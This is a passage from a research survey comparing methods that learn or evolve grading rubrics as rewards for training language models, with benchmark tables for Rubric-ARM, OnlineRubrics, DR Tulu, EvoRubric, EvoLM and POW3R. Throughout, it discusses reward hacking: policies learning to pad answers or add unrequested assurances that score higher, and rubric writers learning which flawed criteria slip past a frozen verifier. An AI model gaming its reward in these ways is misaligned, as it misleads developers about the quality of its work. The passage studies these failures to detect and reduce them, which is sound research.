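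In PReMISE, making criteria harder to exploit didn't improve accuracy. This result may differ from RubricArmor's because RubricArmor can add facts about a particular prompt, while PReMISE's criteria have to suit many prompts. Yang and colleagues report that policies trained on their rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons with policies trained on other prompted rubrics, but they didn't directly measure whether those policies exploited the rubrics less. Because a language model confirms the defects, its mistakes can end up in the rubric.

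Tests with deliberately bad answers may overstate the danger from ordinary ones. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) found that generated rubrics could give such answers at least as much credit as honest ones. But when it sampled five answers from a model that wasn't trying to exploit the rubric, the top-scoring answer was honest in all 13 test environments where this could be checked. This is only mildly reassuring, because reinforcement learning searches much harder than picking the best of five.

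The RubricArmor comparison also included rubric writers trained on preference data, so it roughly tests whether a trained writer has learned standards that another judge can use. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, Rubric-ARM's rubrics averaged 68.5% and Rubric-RM's averaged 68.0%. When each writer was paired with its own judge, on different test sets, Rubric-ARM led by 4.7 points. Most of that lead may therefore come from its judge, or from the fit between judge and writer, rather than from better criteria. The evidence is indirect, because GPT-4.1-mini scored answers one at a time, while both writers had been trained for judges that compare two answers.

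### When a readable rubric explains the verdict

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) states the usual argument for rubrics, that explicit criteria make a reward model easier to interpret and audit.

Reading a rubric can expose a bad criterion. For the RubricBench question about savings on 120,000 over 30 years, Rubric-ARM's rubric writer produced a criterion requiring answers to multiply the "annual amount" by the number of years. The user never mentioned an annual amount, so a reviewer could spot the mistake. A scalar reward model that made the same mistake would output only a number, with no criterion to check.

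But the rubric explains a verdict only if the verdict depends on it. In another example from *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, the prompt required the letter p at least 15 times. Answer A had 16 and answer B had 13, and Rubric-ARM's rubric correctly included the requirement. Its judge chose B every time. When A came first, the stated reason was that only B met the requirement. When B came first, it was that neither did, but that B came closer. The reason changed while the verdict stayed the same, which suggests that the verdict didn't depend on the count.

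The same problem can affect a whole category of prompts. On the safety part of RM-Bench, Chen and colleagues measured 62.3% for Rubric-ARM and 89.2% for Rubric-RM when each used its own judge. When GPT-4.1-mini applied each system's rubrics in the RubricArmor tests, the two scored almost the same, 74.1% and 74.8%. The rubrics therefore don't seem to explain the 27-point gap, and an auditor who compared only the rubrics would probably have missed it.

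A more direct test is to change the criteria and check whether the verdict changes with them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria while keeping the answers the same. A judge that followed the criteria should have reversed its verdict every time. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so for only 16.8% of answers from one model and 32.2% of those from another. This judge is small and older, and some of the failures may come from faulty reversals, because a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the reversed criteria.

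Stronger judges can be much more sensitive to the rubric, as the gains from human rubrics in RubricBench suggest. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had three recent Claude models grade security reports under different rubrics. A report passed only if it met every criterion. Correct reports passed 96% to 100% of the time under hand-written criteria and 0% to 4% under model-written ones. The model-written criteria often required content that wasn't part of the task, such as advice on fixing a problem. Changing the judge changed the pass rate by only a few points.

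How the judge combines the criteria also matters. When Asgari and colleagues tested ten criteria on answers that human annotators had judged faithful to their sources, 41% passed if every criterion had to be met. When the judge read the same criteria as a paragraph and gave one overall verdict, 75% passed, close to the 81% that passed without any rubric. But on the security reports, the paragraph was as strict as the checklist. A judge that gives an overall verdict may follow the rubric closely or mostly ignore it, and readers can't tell which from the rubric's text. A fixed formula at least guarantees that the reward depends on the recorded verdict for each criterion, although those verdicts can still be wrong.

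Removing criteria one at a time can show which ones matter. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) did this with a five-criterion rubric for customer-service agents. Removing the criterion about fulfilling the request lowered accuracy from 77.4% to 75.8%, and removing the one about tool use raised it to 79.0%. Removing any one of the other three did not change accuracy. Those three could still matter together, because if two criteria cover the same fault, removing only one of them has no effect.

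Judging criteria by their wording alone can remove many useful ones. Asgari and colleagues had language models review rubrics without access to labelled examples. Of the 186 criteria the models deleted, 78 had each been the only one to catch some flawed answer, and just 2 had wrongly failed a correct one. One criterion, deleted as vague, checked whether a security report mentioned every other real weakness. Without it, the detection rate for reports that omitted a risk the rubric's author hadn't anticipated fell from 100% to between 8% and 25%.

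## Changing the rubric while the policy is trained

Even a well-trained rubric writer can go out of date if it is frozen while the policy trains. For a given prompt, a frozen writer like Rubric-ARM's produces the same kind of rubric at the policy's first training step and its thousandth, although the policy's answers may be very different by then.

Suppose a policy is learning to summarise leases. At first, half of its summaries leave out the notice period, so a criterion that checks for it separates better summaries from worse ones. A few hundred steps later, every summary includes it, and the criterion has no effect because GRPO uses only the differences in score between answers to the same prompt. The policy may also have started doing something that no answer in the preference data did, such as assuring tenants that the summary would hold up in court. The writer would not have learned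 a criterion against this from that data. If summaries with the assurance happen to score slightly higher, training will make it more common.

Training the writer and the judge together doesn't help with this, so the criteria have to respond to what the policy writes now.

### New criteria from pairs of answers

OnlineRubrics begins with a human-written rubric for each prompt and adds to it during training. At every step, Rezaei and colleagues do the following:

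1. The current policy and a control model both write answers to the prompt. The control is either the starting model or the policy from the previous step.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs, each with one answer from the policy and one from the control. It lists differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria with positive weights. Its instructions tell it to look for reward hacking and to base every criterion on something in one of the two answers.
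3. A second prompt merges duplicates among the new criteria, which leaves about eight.
4. GPT-4.1-mini grades the policy's answers against the human criteria and the new ones together.
5. GRPO updates the policy.

Each step starts with an empty list of new criteria, so a criterion returns only if a later comparison produces it again. Because o3-mini is not trained, any benefit comes from the new criteria, including any information from o3-mini that the policy lacks, and not from learning to write rubrics.

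One training prompt asks for an economical way to make a particular hydrocarbon from glyoxal, and for the hazards involved. The human rubric has 20 criteria, and the version that uses the starting model as its control added 13. One of these forbids switching languages mid-answer, a fault that a chemist writing a rubric would be unlikely to expect. Others require reaction monitoring and advice on scaling up, which the user didn't request. Some repeat human criteria, because the merging step looks for duplicates only among the new ones. For example, the human rubric gives 5 points for starting from glyoxal, and a new criterion gives 4 more for nearly the same thing. The new criteria are worth 43 points in total, compared with 51 for the positively weighted human criteria.

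### OnlineRubrics against fixed rubrics

Rezaei and colleagues compared OnlineRubrics with several other rewards, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy. One baseline used synthetic rubrics, which o3-mini wrote from the prompt alone. Two others extended the human rubrics, one with the generic item from RLCF and the other with criteria that o3-mini drew from single answers. The first table shows results for everyday prompts, with the rubric score based on held-out human rubrics and the win rate measured against the starting model.

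| Reward | Rubric score | Win rate | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.4 | 39.0 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Judge's overall score | 58.8 | 51.3 | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 |
| Synthetic rubrics | 58.8 | 52.8 | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 |
| Human rubrics | 61.0 | 62.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Human rubrics + generic item | 59.4 | 59.1 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
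| Human rubrics + criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 64.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| OnlineRubrics, starting model as control | 62.7 | 67.6 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| OnlineRubrics, previous policy as control | 63.2 | 68.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

The second table covers training on expert problems in science and mathematics. GSM8K is a set of school-level mathematics problems.

| Reward | Rubric score | Win rate | GPQA-Diamond | GSM8K |
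|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.6 | 31.9 | 34.7 | 79.2 |
| Judge's overall score | 36.7 | 44.0 | 34.5 | 79.1 |
| Synthetic rubrics | 37.1 | 46.4 | 36.6 | 79.2 |
| Human rubrics | 39.2 | 51.8 | 36.2 | 79.9 |
| Human rubrics + generic item | 39.7 | 53.3 | 36.6 | 80.1 |
| Human rubrics + criteria from single answers | 40.9 | 57.1 | 33.6 | 78.3 |
| OnlineRubrics, starting model as control | 41.4 | 61.0 | 37.6 | 80.0 |
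| OnlineRubrics, previous policy as control | 41.5 | 56.5 | 38.1 | 80.5 |

Both versions of OnlineRubrics beat the human rubrics on all nine measures, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the measure. With the previous policy as control, the AlpacaEval win rate rose by 8.6 points, but only by 2.4 after correcting for length. The single generic item, which never changes, did almost as well on the corrected measure (30.3 against 30.4). With the starting model as control, more of the gain remained after the correction (3.5 points). The differences on GPQA-Diamond are also small, since 1.9 points is about four of the test's 198 questions.

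It is less clear that the gains come from adapting the rubric as the policy changes. Comparing the current policy's answers with those from one step earlier worked about as well as comparing them with the starting model's. Policies one step apart are nearly identical, so the first comparison is much like comparing two answers from the same policy. Contrast between answers may matter more than detecting what has changed since training began.

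The single-answer baseline doesn't settle the question, because it differs from OnlineRubrics in two ways. It uses one answer instead of a pair, and that answer comes from the starting model instead of the current policy. A better control would have o3-mini compare pairs of answers once, before training, and keep the resulting criteria fixed. The policy would then get the same kind of criteria from the same strong model, and only their timing would differ.

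### Evolving rubrics for a research agent

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) came closer to that control. DR Tulu is a deep research agent, a model that searches the web and scientific papers and then writes a long answer with citations. A rubric for this work has to include facts that the rubric writer may not know, so before training, GPT-4.1 writes an initial rubric for each question from search results. These criteria apply throughout training.

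During training, GPT-4.1 reads all the policy's answers to a question, including what each search found, and proposes more criteria. Some reward useful information that appears in one answer but isn't yet in the rubric. Others penalise bad habits, such as copying passages word for word from a source to make the citations look precise. Because GPT-4.1 can combine the results of several searches, it has information that no single answer had.

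A buffer limits the number of added criteria. The judge marks each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. The system deletes any criterion on which all answers get the same mark, ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their marks, and keeps the highest-ranked. With eight answers and marks of 0 or 1, a criterion that four answers meet has a standard deviation of 0.5, and one that a single answer meets has 0.33. The ranking therefore favours criteria that split the answers evenly. A criterion that identifies a serious error in one of the eight answers could be dropped in favour of a layout criterion that four of them meet.

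Shao and colleagues trained a second policy on only the initial search-based rubrics. Its average score across three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower than that of the policy trained with evolving rubrics, and the gap grew during training. This could be because fixed rubrics become less useful over time, but a simpler possible explanation is that the evolving rubrics accumulate more facts from more searches.

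The quality of the fixed rubric made a difference of similar size. The starting model averaged 54.7 on four benchmarks. After 500 training steps, the average was 54.8 with one general grading prompt, 55.6 with rubrics written without search, and 56.7 with search-based rubrics. Nearly all of this last gain came from a benchmark of questions about scientific literature, where the score rose from 73.4 to 82.8. All three trained policies did worse than the starting model on ResearchQA, another set of research questions.

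The finished DR Tulu reached an average of 65.6, up from 53.9 before reinforcement learning. Most of that improvement probably doesn't depend on the evolving criteria, and it doesn't depend on a strong rubric writer either. When Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, replaced the GPT models as both writer and judge, the average after 1,000 steps was 58.3 instead of 59.6.

### Training the writer alongside the policy

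OnlineRubrics and DR Tulu change the criteria but never train the model that writes them. *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains the rubric writer and the policy as one model, a Qwen3 with 8 or 14 billion parameters. The model answers questions under one prompt and writes rubrics under another, and both tasks update the same weights.

For each question, the model writes eight answers. It then reads them and proposes four sets of up to ten criteria to supplement a base rubric it wrote before training. A frozen copy of the starting model, called the verifier, rejects criteria that are factually wrong, impossible to check, or already in the base rubric. GPT-OSS-120B, which also stays frozen, scores the eight answers against the remaining criteria.

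There are no preference labels, so the writer's reward has to come from these marks and the verifier's decisions. For a set $m$, let $v_m$ be the share of proposed criteria that pass the verifier, and $d_m$ the share of the passing criteria on which the answers get different marks. Let $\rho_m$ be the correlation between the eight total scores under this set and the average scores under the other sets. Apart from some penalties, mainly for long or numerous criteria, the reward is

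$$R_m = v_m\,\big(1 + d_m + \max(0,\rho_m)\big)$$

If the model proposes five criteria, four pass, three of those four split the answers, and the correlation is 0.5, the reward is 0.8 × (1 + 0.75 + 0.5) = 1.8, out of a maximum of 3. The criteria in the set that agrees best with the other three can be added to a memory for that question. The memory holds ten criteria and drops any that every answer now satisfies.

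The reward gives the model little reason to write easy criteria for itself. A criterion that all eight answers meet adds nothing to $d_m$ and doesn't help the policy. The two tasks also have separate advantages, so high-scoring answers earn the model no reward for writing criteria. Criteria that separate the answers for a bad reason are a greater danger. For example, a criterion that requires a table would separate them whenever only some had one. Only the verifier and the agreement term guard against this, and both depend on versions of the same model. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't establish correctness. The base rubric provides some further protection, since it never changes and always counts toward the policy's reward.

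Guan and colleagues trained separate policies for medicine, writing and science and averaged the results over three training seeds. The answers were graded by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which belongs to a different model family from both the policies and the training judge.

| Rubrics used in training | Five-benchmark average, 8B | Five-benchmark average, 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 48.30 | 54.53 |
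| Fixed, written by the starting model | 52.90 | 59.05 |
| Changing, from an untrained writer of the same size | 53.19 | 59.07 |
| EvoRubric | 56.28 | 61.13 |

This comparison separates the effect of revising the criteria during training from the effect of training the rubric writer, two things that most papers change together. Letting an untrained writer revise the criteria improved on fixed rubrics by only 0.29 points for the smaller model and 0.02 for the larger. Training the writer as well added 3.09 and 2.06 points, respectively.

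An ablation in medicine gives a closer test, because it removes only the writer's training loss and keeps the verifier, the memory and the selection rules. The score fell from 45.1 to 41.6 on HealthBench and from 53.8 to 49.9 on LLMEval-Med, a Chinese medical benchmark. Without training for the writer, changing rubrics were still better than fixed ones on HealthBench, where fixed rubrics scored 38.9, but worse on LLMEval-Med, where they scored 53.0. However, the same weights write the rubrics and answer the questions, so learning what separates good answers from bad ones may have improved the answers directly. A version with two separate models would show how much of the gain from training the writer came through the rubrics.

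A stronger rubric writer can partly make up for a lack of training. When GPT-4.1 proposed the criteria, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 42.3 on HealthBench and 52.9 on LLMEval-Med. EvoRubric still scored 2.9 and 0.8 points higher, but the 0.8-point difference is no larger than the spread between EvoRubric's training runs.

Three annotators also compared answers to 50 medical prompts without knowing which policy wrote them. They preferred EvoRubric on 21 prompts (42%) and the untrained-writer version on 14 (28%), a difference that could easily be chance. EvoRubric had a clearer advantage in conciseness, winning 54% to 10%, but it lost slightly on completeness and was about even on factual correctness. By contrast, answers from the medical policies that Mahmoud and colleagues trained on fixed rubrics became longer and more complete but less accurate.

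### Using the policy's progress as the label

EvoLM also uses one model for both tasks but trains them alternately. Li and colleagues update the policy for 50 steps with the writer frozen, then update the writer for 50 steps on answers from the updated policy. The judge, Qwen3-1.7B, stays frozen throughout training.

The writer's labels come from time. For a given question, the system pairs a current answer with one that the policy wrote 20 to 100 steps earlier and treats the current one as better. If $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the scores that the judge gives the newer and older answers under a rubric, the writer's reward is

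$$0.7\,(s^+ - s^-) + 0.3\,f$$

where $f$ is 1 if the rubric has a valid format and 0 otherwise. Scores of 0.8 and 0.5 under a valid rubric give 0.51. The format term matters because without it the share of valid rubrics fell from over 85% to 23%. Easy criteria don't pay here either, since a criterion that both answers meet leaves the gap unchanged.

The method depends on the policy improving. If the policy is learning to pad its answers, the newer answer in each pair will tend to be longer. The writer then gets a higher reward for criteria that favour padding, and these criteria reward the policy for padding further. Nothing outside the loop would correct this. The risk is smaller on the mathematics and coding prompts in the training data, where later answers are more likely to be better in ways a benchmark can confirm. Li and colleagues varied seven design choices, but none of these experiments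 tests for such a loop.

The paper describes two other ways to make pairs. In one, the model guesses which question an answer was responding to, and its answer to the guessed question is used as the worse one. In the other, an answer written with the rubric in the prompt counts as better than an answer written without it. The method section presents a mixture of all three as the default, but the ablations show that the main result comes from the version that uses only newer and older answers. The mixture scored 1.5 points lower.

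The table gives results on twelve benchmarks, including HumanEval+, which tests code generation, and AlpacaEval, the only test of open-ended writing. The averages for the other ten come from the published scores. In the second row, the writer trained first, then stayed frozen while the policy trained.

| Reward | HumanEval+ | AlpacaEval | Other ten | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoLM | 86.2 | 42.2 | 70.3 | 69.3 |
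| EvoLM's writer, trained first and frozen | 80.2 | 35.1 | 70.4 | 68.3 |
| Rubric-ARM's writer and judge, frozen | 78.4 | 35.9 | 69.5 | 67.5 |
| Rubrics from prompted Qwen3-8B | 73.7 | 45.9 | 69.1 | 67.5 |
| Rubrics from prompted GPT-4.1 | 58.7 | 45.5 | 69.6 | 66.7 |
| Skywork, a scalar reward model | 47.9 | 28.3 | 64.0 | 59.7 |

Li and colleagues attribute EvoLM's 1-point lead over the frozen writer to rubrics that adapt to the policy. The lead comes entirely from HumanEval+ and AlpacaEval, and the frozen writer was level on the other ten benchmarks. The two writers also learned from different pairs, because newer and older answers exist only if the policy is changing. HumanEval+ also accounts for 2.3 points of EvoLM's 2.6-point lead over GPT-4.1's rubrics. On AlpacaEval, the benchmark closest to the tasks that need rubrics, both prompted models produced better policies than EvoLM did.

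A difference of 1 point is also small compared with the effect of EvoLM's own settings. The average ranged from 66.5 to 69.3 depending on the size of the judge, and larger judges did not consistently do better. The frequency of switching between training the policy and training the writer mattered less. The average was 67.9 when switching every 2 steps, 69.3 every 50 steps, and 68.7 every 100 steps. If the main benefit came from following the policy closely, switching every 2 steps should have scored highest, but it scored lowest.

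Other methods time the updates differently. *EvoRubrics* (2026), a separate method despite its name, updates the writer and the policy within each training step, on the grounds that a writer updated once per pass through the data lags behind the policy. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) compares a method that adapts to the reward with EvoLM, which uses fixed 50-step phases, and reports that the adaptive method's rubrics separate good answers from bad ones more reliably.

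A rubric writer that has adapted to one policy can still be useful for training another. Li and colleagues froze EvoLM's writer and used it to train two new policies. Qwen3-4B averaged 65.2 with the writer's rubrics and 64.4 with GPT-4.1's, and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 46.9 and 45.7, respectively. At least some of what the writer learned therefore doesn't depend on the policy it adapted to.

### Moving only the weights

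A developer can also keep the human criteria and change only how strongly each one influences training. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose one such method, POW3R, in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*. They argue that a rubric's weights normally both record how important each criterion is in a finished answer and determine how much the policy learns from that criterion at a given moment.

A criterion's importance to people can differ widely from its influence on the policy update. If a share $p$ of the answers to a prompt meets a criterion of weight $w$, and the criteria are independent, that criterion adds $w^2\,p(1-p)$ to the variance of the rewards. A criterion worth 10 points adds nothing when all or none of the answers meet it, and 5.9 when one answer in 16 does. A criterion worth 5 points adds 6.25 when half of the answers meet it, so it has more influence on the update than the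 10-point criterion does in any of these cases, although people consider it half as important.

POW3R gives more training weight to criteria that currently separate the policy's answers, since the policy can learn from those now. It doesn't try to restore the human priorities within each update, but evaluation still uses the human weights and the balance between categories of criteria. The changed training weights could sometimes reverse a ranking. Suppose one answer meets only a 10-point criterion and another meets only a 5-point one. If the training weight of the second criterion rises to 12 while the first stays at 10, the policy learns to prefer the answer that people would rank lower. The method relies on such losses being temporary, because the training weights shift again once most answers meet the easier criterion. Evaluating the policy with the original weights would show whether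 the losses persist.

Tyagi and colleagues tested POW3R with three starting models on two datasets, one with images and one with text only. They measured the average rubric reward and the share of prompts on which an answer met every required criterion. POW3R beat ordinary GRPO with the same rubrics in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same level in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), which applies a statistical theory of test questions to rubrics, independently found that POW3R gives a modest gain over ordinary GRPO. On both of its overall measures, the paper's own method beat ordinary GRPO by 1.7 points and POW3R by 0.8, so POW3R was 0.9 points ahead of ordinary GRPO. Much of POW3R's appeal is therefore its speed. It also avoids unreviewed criteria, but this means it can't respond to a fault that the human rubric doesn't mention.

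### The costs of a moving target

When the criteria change during training, rewards from different steps are no longer comparable. Suppose an answer earns all 8 points of a rubric and scores 1. If the system then adds criteria worth 4 points that the answer doesn't meet, the same answer scores 8/12, or 0.67. This doesn't interfere with GRPO, but a developer can no longer judge progress from the training curve. In DR Tulu's training, higher rewards didn't necessarily go with higher benchmark scores, although changing criteria may not be the only reason. Reward hacking also becomes harder to detect. The exploitation rate that Mahmoud and colleagues used compares verdicts on the same criterion at successive checkpoints, so it can't be computed for a criterion that exists for only one step.

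The usual remedy is to keep a second, fixed standard. Rezaei and colleagues measured progress on held-out human rubrics, and Guan and colleagues plotted scores on the base rubric alone. Either standard can be used to track the policy over time, but neither measures the qualities that only the new criteria describe.

When criteria appear during training, people can't review them before the policy learns from them. To measure the consequences, Guan and colleagues had three annotators check the criteria in memory for 20 medical prompts after each pass through the training data.

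| Version | Invalid after pass 1 (%) | Pass 2 (%) | Pass 3 (%) | Pass 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoRubric, 8B | 1.1 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| EvoRubric, 14B | 1.2 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| 8B without the verifier | 12.1 | 24.2 | 33.1 | 39.1 |

Without the verifier, the rubric writer increasingly produced criteria that separated answers for bad reasons, most often because the criteria contained factual errors. The policy trained on these criteria scored 47.8 on LLMEval-Med, below the starting model's 49.3. Its HealthBench score was only 2 points below EvoRubric's, so a developer who looked only at HealthBench could have missed the problem.

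The verifier greatly reduced the errors but didn't stop their growth. The exact rate is uncertain because the counts are small (8 invalid criteria out of 157 for the smaller model at the end). A rise is still plausible because the writer trains against a frozen verifier that agreed with the annotators on only 78.5% of criteria. The writer can learn which bad criteria pass, just as a policy can learn which bad answers a judge accepts. The criteria also became more repetitive. For the smaller model, the share of stored criteria that were valid, distinct and absent from the base rubric fell from 89% to 75%.

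A model that writes both the answers and the rubrics may also come to reward its own style. Direct measurements are scarce. In EvoRubric's final audit, criteria that demanded an irrelevant format made up 5.2% of the total without the verifier and 1.3% with it. Li and colleagues also tried separate models for the policy and the rubric writer, and the policy's average score was 69.3 with either shared or separate models. This suggests that sharing a model doesn't reduce ability, but eleven of their twelve benchmarks would barely detect a preference for a particular style. Human comparisons of open-ended answers from the two versions would be more informative.

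The extra computation varies a great deal. For each prompt, OnlineRubrics adds eight comparisons, a merging call and the control model's answers. In EvoRubric, if each of the four sets contains ten valid criteria and the memory is full, the judge gives up to 464 verdicts per prompt, compared with at most 64 for the base rubric alone. Using a stronger model to write the rubrics can be fairly cheap by comparison. In the medical experiment, using GPT-4.1 for this cost about $186 per training run, not counting the judge.

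While the policy trains, EvoLM needs one rubric and eight scores per prompt, the same as a fixed rubric writer that runs locally. RLCER, an earlier method that also trains the writer with the policy, writes a rubric for each of the eight answers and needs 64 judge calls per prompt. But EvoLM's comparison used 500 policy updates for every method, and EvoLM alternates these with roughly as many writer updates, in which the judge scores two answers under eight rubrics for every prompt. With equal total computation, the baselines could have trained their policies for longer.

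## What learned rubrics change in the trained models

A developer can avoid most of these drawbacks by freezing the rubric writer and the judge before policy training begins. Rubric-RM, Rubric-ARM, Rubric-ARROW and C2 all do this. They predict preferences better than the untrained models they started from, but more accurate predictions don't guarantee a better policy.

### Why a more accurate judge may not train a better policy

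Accuracy counts all wrong verdicts equally, but some do more harm than others in policy training. Suppose judge A picks the wrong answer at random on 20% of pairs. Judge B errs on only 10%, but these are exactly the pairs in which the worse answer is padded. With judge A, the better answer still wins 80% of comparisons of every kind, so DPO pushes the policy in the right direction, but more weakly. With judge B, a padded answer never loses to a concise one, so the policy learns to pad its answers.

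The pairs in accuracy tests also differ from those in policy training. For FollowBench and InfoBench, Liu and colleagues chose pairs in which one answer meets every constraint and the other breaks at least one. Two answers sampled from the same policy may differ much less. If they have the same fault, comparing them can't train the policy to avoid it, even with a perfect judge.

C2's results show that accuracy and policy quality can be only loosely related. Kawabata and Sugawara had the starting model write eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts that they hadn't used for reward-model training. A reward model then chose pairs of answers for DPO through a tournament. The baseline was a judge trained on the same preferences without rubrics. The table shows win rates as percentages.

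| Starting model and benchmark | Before training | DPO, judge without rubrics | DPO, C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B-SFT, AlpacaEval | 7.5 | 13.1 | 18.3 |
| Tulu3-8B-SFT, AlpacaEval, length-corrected | 12.8 | 19.0 | 25.0 |
| Tulu3-8B-SFT, Arena-Hard | 13.3 | 21.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | 39.2 | 41.2 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval, length-corrected | 37.4 | 38.2 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard | 70.1 | 71.8 | 74.6 |

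C2 produced the better policy in all six comparisons, but a larger gain in judge accuracy didn't bring a larger gain in the policy. Averaged over four benchmarks, C2 was more accurate than the baseline judge by 3.3 points with Tulu3 and 3.8 with Qwen3, while the policy's length-corrected win rate rose by 6.0 points with Tulu3 and 2.7 with Qwen3. The mismatch is larger on RM-Bench, where C2's accuracy gain was 0.7 points with Tulu3 and 6.5 with Qwen3.

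Kawabata and Sugawara suggest that Qwen3's earlier training made its answers less varied, so a better judge has less to choose between. Tulu3 also started with much lower scores and had more room to improve. C2's extra computation may explain part of its advantage, since Kawabata and Sugawara matched computation when comparing accuracy but not when training policies.

Jiang and colleagues found a case in which the more accurate reward model produced the worse policy. RIFL predicted preferences 2.4 points more accurately than the version of Rubric-ARROW trained only with SFT. But after GRPO, the policy trained with RIFL as the reward averaged 61.9 on IFEval and AlpacaEval, while the policy trained with the SFT-only Rubric-ARROW averaged 63.6. Another run might reverse the order, but the extra accuracy clearly didn't guarantee a better policy.

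### Separating two gains in Rubric-ARM's experiments

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct once with Rubric-ARM and once with Rubric-RM. The comparison shows how much of the total improvement a separately trained pair already provides and how much Rubric-ARM adds. They ran both single-round and iterative DPO. In iterative DPO, the updated policy generates new answers, the same frozen reward model labels them, and training continues on the new preference pairs.

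| Benchmark | Starting model | DPO, Rubric-RM | DPO, Rubric-ARM | Iterative DPO, Rubric-RM | Iterative DPO, Rubric-ARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 52.9 | 57.8 | 56.3 | 58.8 |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 42.8 | 53.1 | 59.5 | 56.7 | 58.9 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 47.0 | 47.1 | 50.1 | 52.0 |
| AlpacaEval, length-corrected | 36.2 | 41.3 | 42.5 | 42.0 | 44.0 |
| Average of these four | 41.0 | 48.6 | 51.7 | 51.3 | 53.4 |
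| WildBench | 48.7 | 53.6 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.7 |
| IFEval | 77.3 | 79.5 | 80.4 | 79.4 | 80.8 |
| InfoBench | 78.1 | 83.0 | 83.7 | 83.3 | 85.0 |

After one round of DPO, Rubric-RM raised the average on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval by 7.6 points, and Rubric-ARM added another 3.1. On WildBench, which uses requests from real users, Rubric-RM raised the score by 4.9 points and Rubric-ARM added 0.1. The corresponding gains were 2.2 and 0.9 points on IFEval, and 4.9 and 0.7 on InfoBench. Rubric-RM, the separately trained pair, therefore accounts for 71% to 98% of the total improvement, depending on the measure.

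The 3.1-point lead also comes almost entirely from one benchmark. Rubric-ARM beat Rubric-RM by 4.9 and 6.4 points on the two Arena-Hard measures but by only 0.1 and 1.2 on the two AlpacaEval measures. One Arena-Hard score is the other corrected for style, so the average counts the Arena-Hard result twice. On WildBench, a gain of 1.9 points on requests for information roughly offset a loss of 2.0 on mathematics, and scores in the other categories barely changed.

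With iterative DPO, Rubric-ARM's advantage is more consistent. It led Rubric-RM by 1.4 points on IFEval, 1.7 on InfoBench, 1.7 on IFBench (35.4 to 33.7), another test of instruction following, 1.7 on WildBench, and 2.1 on the average of Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. Within WildBench, however, the lead was largest in mathematics (2.7 points) and coding (2.4) and smallest in creative tasks (0.3), where developers most need rubrics.

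The separate creative-writing test also showed almost no difference between learned and fixed rubrics. On the Creative Writing Benchmark, policies trained with Rubric-ARM scored 39.0 after one round and 39.3 after several. Xu and colleagues list 38.8 for the fixed rubrics of Rubrics as Rewards, but they took that figure from another paper, so it is uncertain which method did better.

More training with the older reward model, Rubric-RM, can close some of the gap with the newer one, Rubric-ARM. On the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval average, iterative DPO with Rubric-RM reached 51.3, almost the 51.7 that Rubric-ARM reached in one round. On IFEval, further rounds with Rubric-RM didn't change the score. Rubric-ARM's average kept rising over the three rounds that Xu and colleagues ran, so they found no general decline from reward hacking, though three rounds is a short test.

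As with accuracy, none of these comparisons separates the effect of joint training from that of the added reinforcement learning, so joint training could explain anywhere from none to all of the 3.1 points.

### Online training and Rubric-ARROW

Xu and colleagues also used Rubric-ARM as the reward for GRPO and compared the resulting policy with one trained using RM-R1, a single model that writes criteria and judges in one output. Averaged over IFEval, IFBench and AlpacaEval, the starting model scored 46.8, the policy trained with RM-R1 scored 52.3, and the one trained with Rubric-ARM scored 55.4. The experiment did not include Rubric-RM, so it doesn't show whether that separately trained pair of models would have done as well as Rubric-ARM.

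Jiang and colleagues made the missing kind of comparison for Rubric-ARROW by running GRPO with both the full system and its separately trained, SFT-only version. The IFEval column averages the four scores they report for that benchmark.

| Reward for GRPO | IFEval | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 | 56.1 |
| RIFL | 78.6 | 47.8 | 42.4 | 61.9 |
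| Skywork | 77.9 | 50.5 | 45.6 | 63.0 |
| RM-R1 | 78.4 | 53.2 | 42.7 | 63.2 |
| Rubric-ARROW, SFT only | 79.0 | 51.4 | 44.9 | 63.6 |
| Rubric-ARROW | 80.7 | 50.9 | 49.3 | 65.4 |

The SFT-only version raised the average by 7.5 points, and alternating reinforcement learning added 1.8. The scalar reward model Skywork did nearly as well as the SFT-only version, so most of the improvement doesn't require rubrics.

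On uncorrected AlpacaEval, the full Rubric-ARROW system scored slightly below its own SFT-only version and 2.3 points below RM-R1. It led RM-R1 only after the correction for length, by 6.6 points. The correction lowered the score of RM-R1's policy by more than 10 points and that of Rubric-ARROW's by less than 2, which suggests that Rubric-ARROW relied much less on long answers to win.

The DPO experiments give the same comparison on more benchmarks.

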